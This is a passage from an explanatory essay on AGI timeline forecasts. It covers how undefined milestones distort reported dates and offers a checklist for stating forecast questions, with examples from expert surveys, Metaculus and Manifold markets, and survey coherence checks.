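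Commercial interests don't always favor an early date, however. Under its old contract with OpenAI, Microsoft stood to lose its rights to new models once OpenAI reached AGI, so Microsoft had reason to prefer a strict definition and OpenAI a loose one. Yet in 2023 Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI, while Altman called it "still flawed, still limited", the opposite of what those incentives would predict.

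80,000 Hours advises against dismissing company leaders' dates altogether, because the leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else. It judges that they have been too optimistic but still among the most accurate about recent progress, and that AGI will probably arrive later than they say, perhaps by only a few years. When Brockman said AGI would come within a couple of years, OpenAI had reportedly just finished the first stage of training a new model, which outsiders could not examine. But seeing the next model early helps most with forecasting the next year or two, and it reveals little about how quickly employers will adopt the technology.

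Halperin suggests checking real interest rates, which doesn't require defining AGI. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth sharply, these rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Roytburg reports that Astra's release barely moved them, which is evidence that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon. Astra could still be AGI, because a system could match human abilities years before it changed the growth rate.

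### What follows from a date without a definition

Suppose a chief executive says her median date for AGI is 2030 but doesn't define AGI. A listener assumes she means AI that can do half of all remote tasks, 90% of them, or all of them. Whichever she means, the ordering rule implies that her median is 2030 or earlier for half of tasks and 2030 or later for all of them. Her median for 90% could be earlier or later than 2030. If she says just that AGI *could* arrive by 2030, the listener learns only that she gives the easiest of the three milestones some chance of being reached by then. If 2030 is her company's goal, the date doesn't imply any probability.

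When a company leader says AGI has already arrived, readers can use that date to infer something about the leader's definition. If Astra is AGI in Huang's sense, his definition can't require anything Astra can't do. For example, it can't require a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software. If Marcus is right about Astra, it also can't require more than one or two of his ten tasks.

Changes in a forecast date are harder to interpret when the leader hasn't defined AGI. Within months, Brockman went from expecting AGI in the next couple of years to suggesting that it had arrived. AI may have improved faster than he expected, or he may have used a lower standard for AGI than the one he described in the spring.

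## How to state a milestone when publishing a forecast

Readers have to guess what a company leader means by "AGI in 2030". Anyone who publishes a forecast can prevent such guessing by stating the specifics, since most misreadings of AI dates begin when one specific fact about the forecast is left out as the question is turned into a headline.

### A reporting checklist

Each item below has one reason, in most cases an actual mistake or a measured effect.

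| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact question, with its instructions and examples | The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described its AGI milestone in two different ways |
| Work covered | The title of Metaculus's strong question gives no hint that a robot must assemble a model car |
| Share of work, and the humans for comparison | In the 2018 survey, going from 90% to 99% of paid tasks made the median date 25 years later |
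| Cost limit | AI that costs a hundred times a worker's wage meets some definitions of AGI and fails others |
| Feasibility or deployment | Sarma and colleagues took a question about what "could be built" to be about economic deployment |
| Who decides that the milestone has arrived | A forecast that 23% of a panel would vote "rapid" became a 23% chance of rapid progress |
| Conditions | Some AI Futures Project authors assumed no deliberate slowdown, while the group's supplementary material implied the opposite |
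| Chance of "never" | The experts' 2050 date leaves out their 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 |
| Several quantiles | "Four years" hides the fact that Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates are more than twenty years apart |
| Question format and pooling method | Asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the median wait for AI that can do every task |
| Date of the answers | PYMNTS presented two-year-old answers as new |
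| Who answered this question, and how many | Campanella credited nearly 3,000 experts with a date that came from 1,714 |

The evidence of an effect on forecast dates is strongest for the share of work and the question format, since changing either has moved dates by more than a decade. It is weakest for the cost limit, because none of these surveys varied it alone.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of the AI Impacts surveys, would also state whether forecasters gave their independent impression or an all-things-considered view that takes account of what others think. A hundred matching forecasts are much weaker evidence if the forecasters deferred to one another.

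Even careful researchers shorten their own questions when they report results. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They reused the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and asked for the probability that each would be an expert panel's most common choice at the end of that year. Respondents therefore gave probabilities, unlike in the earlier question about vote shares. But in the paper's key findings, the average economist gives a 61.4% probability "to moderate or rapid progress", with no mention of a panel. The full question also included the average answers from an earlier panel, which may have pulled respondents toward those figures.

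### The 2050 headline, rewritten

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" is a natural summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 result. The Forecasting Research Institute itself used a similar subheading, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and omits the condition attached to that date. This sentence is more complete:

> AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median 80% chance that most of their panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date, if the panel does agree, was 2050. AGI here means AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost.

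A forecast stated this way is long, but a newspaper could move the definition into a second sentence. In a headline, the condition is most worth keeping because it takes few words: "Experts' median date for AGI is 2050, if it comes before 2100". The article would then need to define AGI and describe the panel.

"Experts see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050" would be shorter still, but the institute did not report that figure.

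In a table, the same forecast could look like this:

| Milestone | Chance | Dates if it happens (25%, 50%, 75%) | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most panelists agree that AGI exists (on sale; beats 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation; at most 5 times human cost) | 80% before 2100 | 2039, 2050, 2065 | Panel experts, 20 April–11 May 2026; medians |

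The entry should also say how many experts answered, but the announcement gives no number for this question.

### What forecasters already publish

AI Impacts nearly meets the checklist. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) promised respondents to publish summary results and an anonymized dataset. A post about the next round, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, links to the full set of anonymized responses. Because those data were public, Adamczewski could test whether the pooling method had created the gap between tasks and occupations. Longterm Wiki notes that he also published his code. Open data can't include answers to questions respondents were never asked, though, such as what they took a "task" to be.

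Forecasting platforms publish resolution criteria with each question, but the criteria can become outdated, as Metaculus's reference to the defunct Loebner Prize shows. Matthew Barnett, who writes questions for the site, came to see an earlier definition of AGI as outdated and proposed a new question as a clearer alternative. The new question opened in July 2022 and relies on a single Turing test. The AI must talk with judges for at least two hours while pretending to be human. The judges and the human participants must all have expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails, and must try in good faith to expose the AI. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.

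These criteria are unusually thorough, but they don't fix the number of judges. Suppose an AI has a 25% chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others. With two judges it passes 44% of the time, because fooling one is enough, and with 20 judges it passes about 1% of the time. The question also resolves on the first pass, so repeated attempts make a pass more likely. In ten tests with four judges each, the same AI would have a 95% chance of passing at least once. Metaculus's administrators can reject a badly designed test, so the forecast still depends partly on their judgment.

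Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and societal change, and also consider defining AGI by inputs, such as the computing power used in training. Regulators can observe inputs fairly easily, but the same input can produce different capabilities, and developers can stay just below a threshold. In 2024 policy exercises that Sarma and colleagues cite, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, so leaving a milestone undefined can affect decisions as well as headlines.

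Stein-Perlman goes further and argues that the usual labels are poor forecasting targets. AGI has no agreed test, and its name draws attention to generality when the level of capability matters more. HLMI, which covers every task, is better defined but will arrive after the developments that most need attention. Transformative AI is defined as AI that "precipitates" a transition like the industrial revolution, and he argues that this doesn't always settle which year's AI was transformative. If the AI of 2025 would transform the world in ten years without further progress, and the AI of 2026 would do it in one, then the 2026 systems would bring about the transition even though the 2025 systems were capable of it.

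### Checking answers for coherence

A clear question can still get contradictory answers. Karger and colleagues could look for contradictions because their participants gave linked forecasts. For economic growth, for example, each person gave an overall forecast, a probability for each AI scenario, and a growth forecast for each scenario. The researchers flagged an answer if:

- the overall forecast differed from the probability-weighted average of the scenario forecasts by more than five times its own size;
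- the overall forecast was outside the range of the three scenario forecasts;
- the scenario forecasts were out of order, for example with the highest growth under moderate progress;
- AI progress had the opposite effect to the one that more than 85% of participants expected;
- the effect of AI progress changed direction between 2030 and 2050;
- a value was outside preset bounds, such as yearly growth below −2% or above 30%;
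- unemployment and the employment shares of three types of job added up to more than 100%.

Only the second rule led the researchers to exclude forecasts, and the mathematics supports that choice. Participants gave medians, and the median of a mixture need not equal the average of its parts. In an example from the paper, a forecaster sees a 40% chance of rapid progress, with growth of around 8%, and a 60% chance of slower progress, with growth of around 2%. The weighted average is 4.4%, but her overall median is only about 2.6%, because most of her probability is on the slower futures. A strict version of the first rule would wrongly accuse her of inconsistency. (The actual rule is so lenient that someone who forecasts 2.5% growth fails it only if her scenarios imply growth above 15% or below −10%.)

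But her overall median can't be higher than her highest scenario median. In every scenario, growth has at least a 50% chance of being at or below that value, so the same is true overall. By the same reasoning, her overall median can't be lower than her lowest scenario median.

The researchers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters about their flagged answers and explained each problem. Participants could revise or keep their forecasts, and those who spent substantial time on the review could receive another $50. The researchers did not contact the public. They then removed a person's forecasts for any outcome and year that still broke the second rule.

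| Group | Respondents | Absent from the growth results | Absent from the labor-force results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 5 (7%) | 9 (13%) |
| AI experts | 52 | 5 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 3 (8%) | 4 (11%) |
| Public | 401 | 140 (35%) | 175 (44%) |

These shares may slightly overstate the failure rates, because the charts behind them leave out anyone with a missing forecast for either 2030 or 2050. Members of the public also had no chance to correct mistakes, so their higher failure rate doesn't show that they reason several times worse than economists. More strikingly, around a tenth of the specialists still had an incoherent forecast after the researchers offered them a chance to fix it.

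The whole process hardly changed the groups' medians. No group's median growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point. The economists' forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid progress, for example, went from 3.5% to 3.3%. Median forecasts of labor force participation moved by about one point at most.

Forecast dates for AI milestones could be sensitive to small changes in probability. The 2023 survey's pooled curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rises by less than half a percentage point a year between 2047 and 2110, so lowering it by one point there would delay a date by about two years.

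A survey of milestones could strictly enforce the ordering rule. It could also query anyone who gives a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one, or who gives a 50% date after calling "never" the more likely outcome. The deadline check would have been useful in the follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the experts' median probability of very fast growth by 2100 was lower than their median for 2070.

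Checks for unusual answers are riskier, because querying every date that most respondents would find surprising pressures people with minority views, who may be right. Karger and colleagues told participants that they could keep such forecasts, and the revisions did not consistently make the results more cautious. Publishing the original answers beside the revised ones lets readers check for this pressure.

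### Precision and relevance

Precise criteria are useful mainly because they let people find out who was right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* could rank 421 forecasters because they had answered specific questions about a single year. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its spring 2026 panel for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, on METR's measure. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. No comparable result could show so quickly that a forecast for "AGI" was too cautious.

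People rarely care about a forecast question's criteria for their own sake. The tests in both Metaculus questions about general AI are short, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to manage a project that lasts for weeks. Defenders reply, plausibly, that a system able to pass such different tests would probably be good at much else, but the forecast is then only indirect evidence about the ability people want to know about. Sarma and colleagues add that narrower targets are easier to reach, which probably makes forecasting platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

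A contributor to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a discussion of forecasts by the Samotsvety team, cares most about existential risk and describes the same problem in choosing a milestone for it. Economic growth is measurable but will probably lag behind the most advanced systems, which may be the most dangerous ones. Another candidate milestone is the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year. Anyone with the statistics could check that, but a catastrophe could happen before AI met any given definition of AGI. The date when humanity loses control would be more relevant but much harder to define.

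Some forecasters keep the milestone loose. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* aims to avoid "getting backed into a corner on a definition" that violates the spirit of the question. It uses as its guide a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote employee's job. The market treats Barnett's Turing test as necessary but not sufficient, so its AGI date should be no earlier than the date for that test. The loose milestone needed a growing list of clarifications, and the market's creator told people not to trade until they had asked enough questions to agree on what they were predicting.

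One reply to Stein-Perlman was that vagueness may be unavoidable, since nobody knows exactly what form a dangerous future AI would take. That uncertainty is a good reason not to commit to a particular exam or video game decades in advance, but it doesn't justify leaving out whether "AGI" includes physical work and whether it requires doing half of tasks or 99%. Stating those choices makes two forecasts comparable today, even if no test could settle either one. Exact tests are worth some loss of meaning for a milestone expected in 2028, because forecasters will soon learn from the result. They are worth less for one expected in 2050, since the tests may be obsolete long before then.

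### Several milestones and stable wording

A survey can cover both precision and relevance by pairing a direct question with scoreable ones, as titotal recommends for the panel in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Respondents could also date an ordered set of milestones, such as AI that can do 50%, 90% and 99% of remote work, along with a nearer milestone that has a public test. The gaps between the dates would show where they expect progress to slow, and dating 99% before 90% would reveal an inconsistency. Nearer milestones are also more useful to governments. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

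Success on the nearer questions would not prove that someone's later dates are good, since the 2019 survey found no significant relationship between the two. Longer questionnaires also take more time to answer, and seeing all the milestones together may change people's answers. A survey team could measure that effect by showing all the milestones on one page to a random half of respondents and only one milestone to each of the others.

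To track opinion over time, a team needs to keep its wording the same, even if the wording is imperfect. The Forecasting Research Institute's ten-level scale of technological importance is too loose to score exactly, but repeating it revealed a change. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level for AI by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. Such a comparison assumes that respondents understood the words the same way both times.

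Sometimes a definition has to change. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says that much of the 2019 survey's data is not directly comparable with AI Impacts' results because the 2019 team reworded so many questions, including the definition of HLMI. In 2019, only people from the 2016 survey saw the original wording, so any difference between answers to the two wordings could come from the wording, the respondents, or both.

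A bridging question would have separated the effect of the new definition from the change in opinion. For one round, the team gives the old wording to a random half of the respondents and the new wording to the rest. If the previous date was 2060, and the old wording now gives 2050 while the new wording gives 2040, then opinion has moved the date by ten years and the definition has moved it by another ten. A team that had used only the new wording would have reported a twenty-year shift. AI Impacts could use the same method to correct the mismatch between the fixed years in its questions about tasks and occupations.
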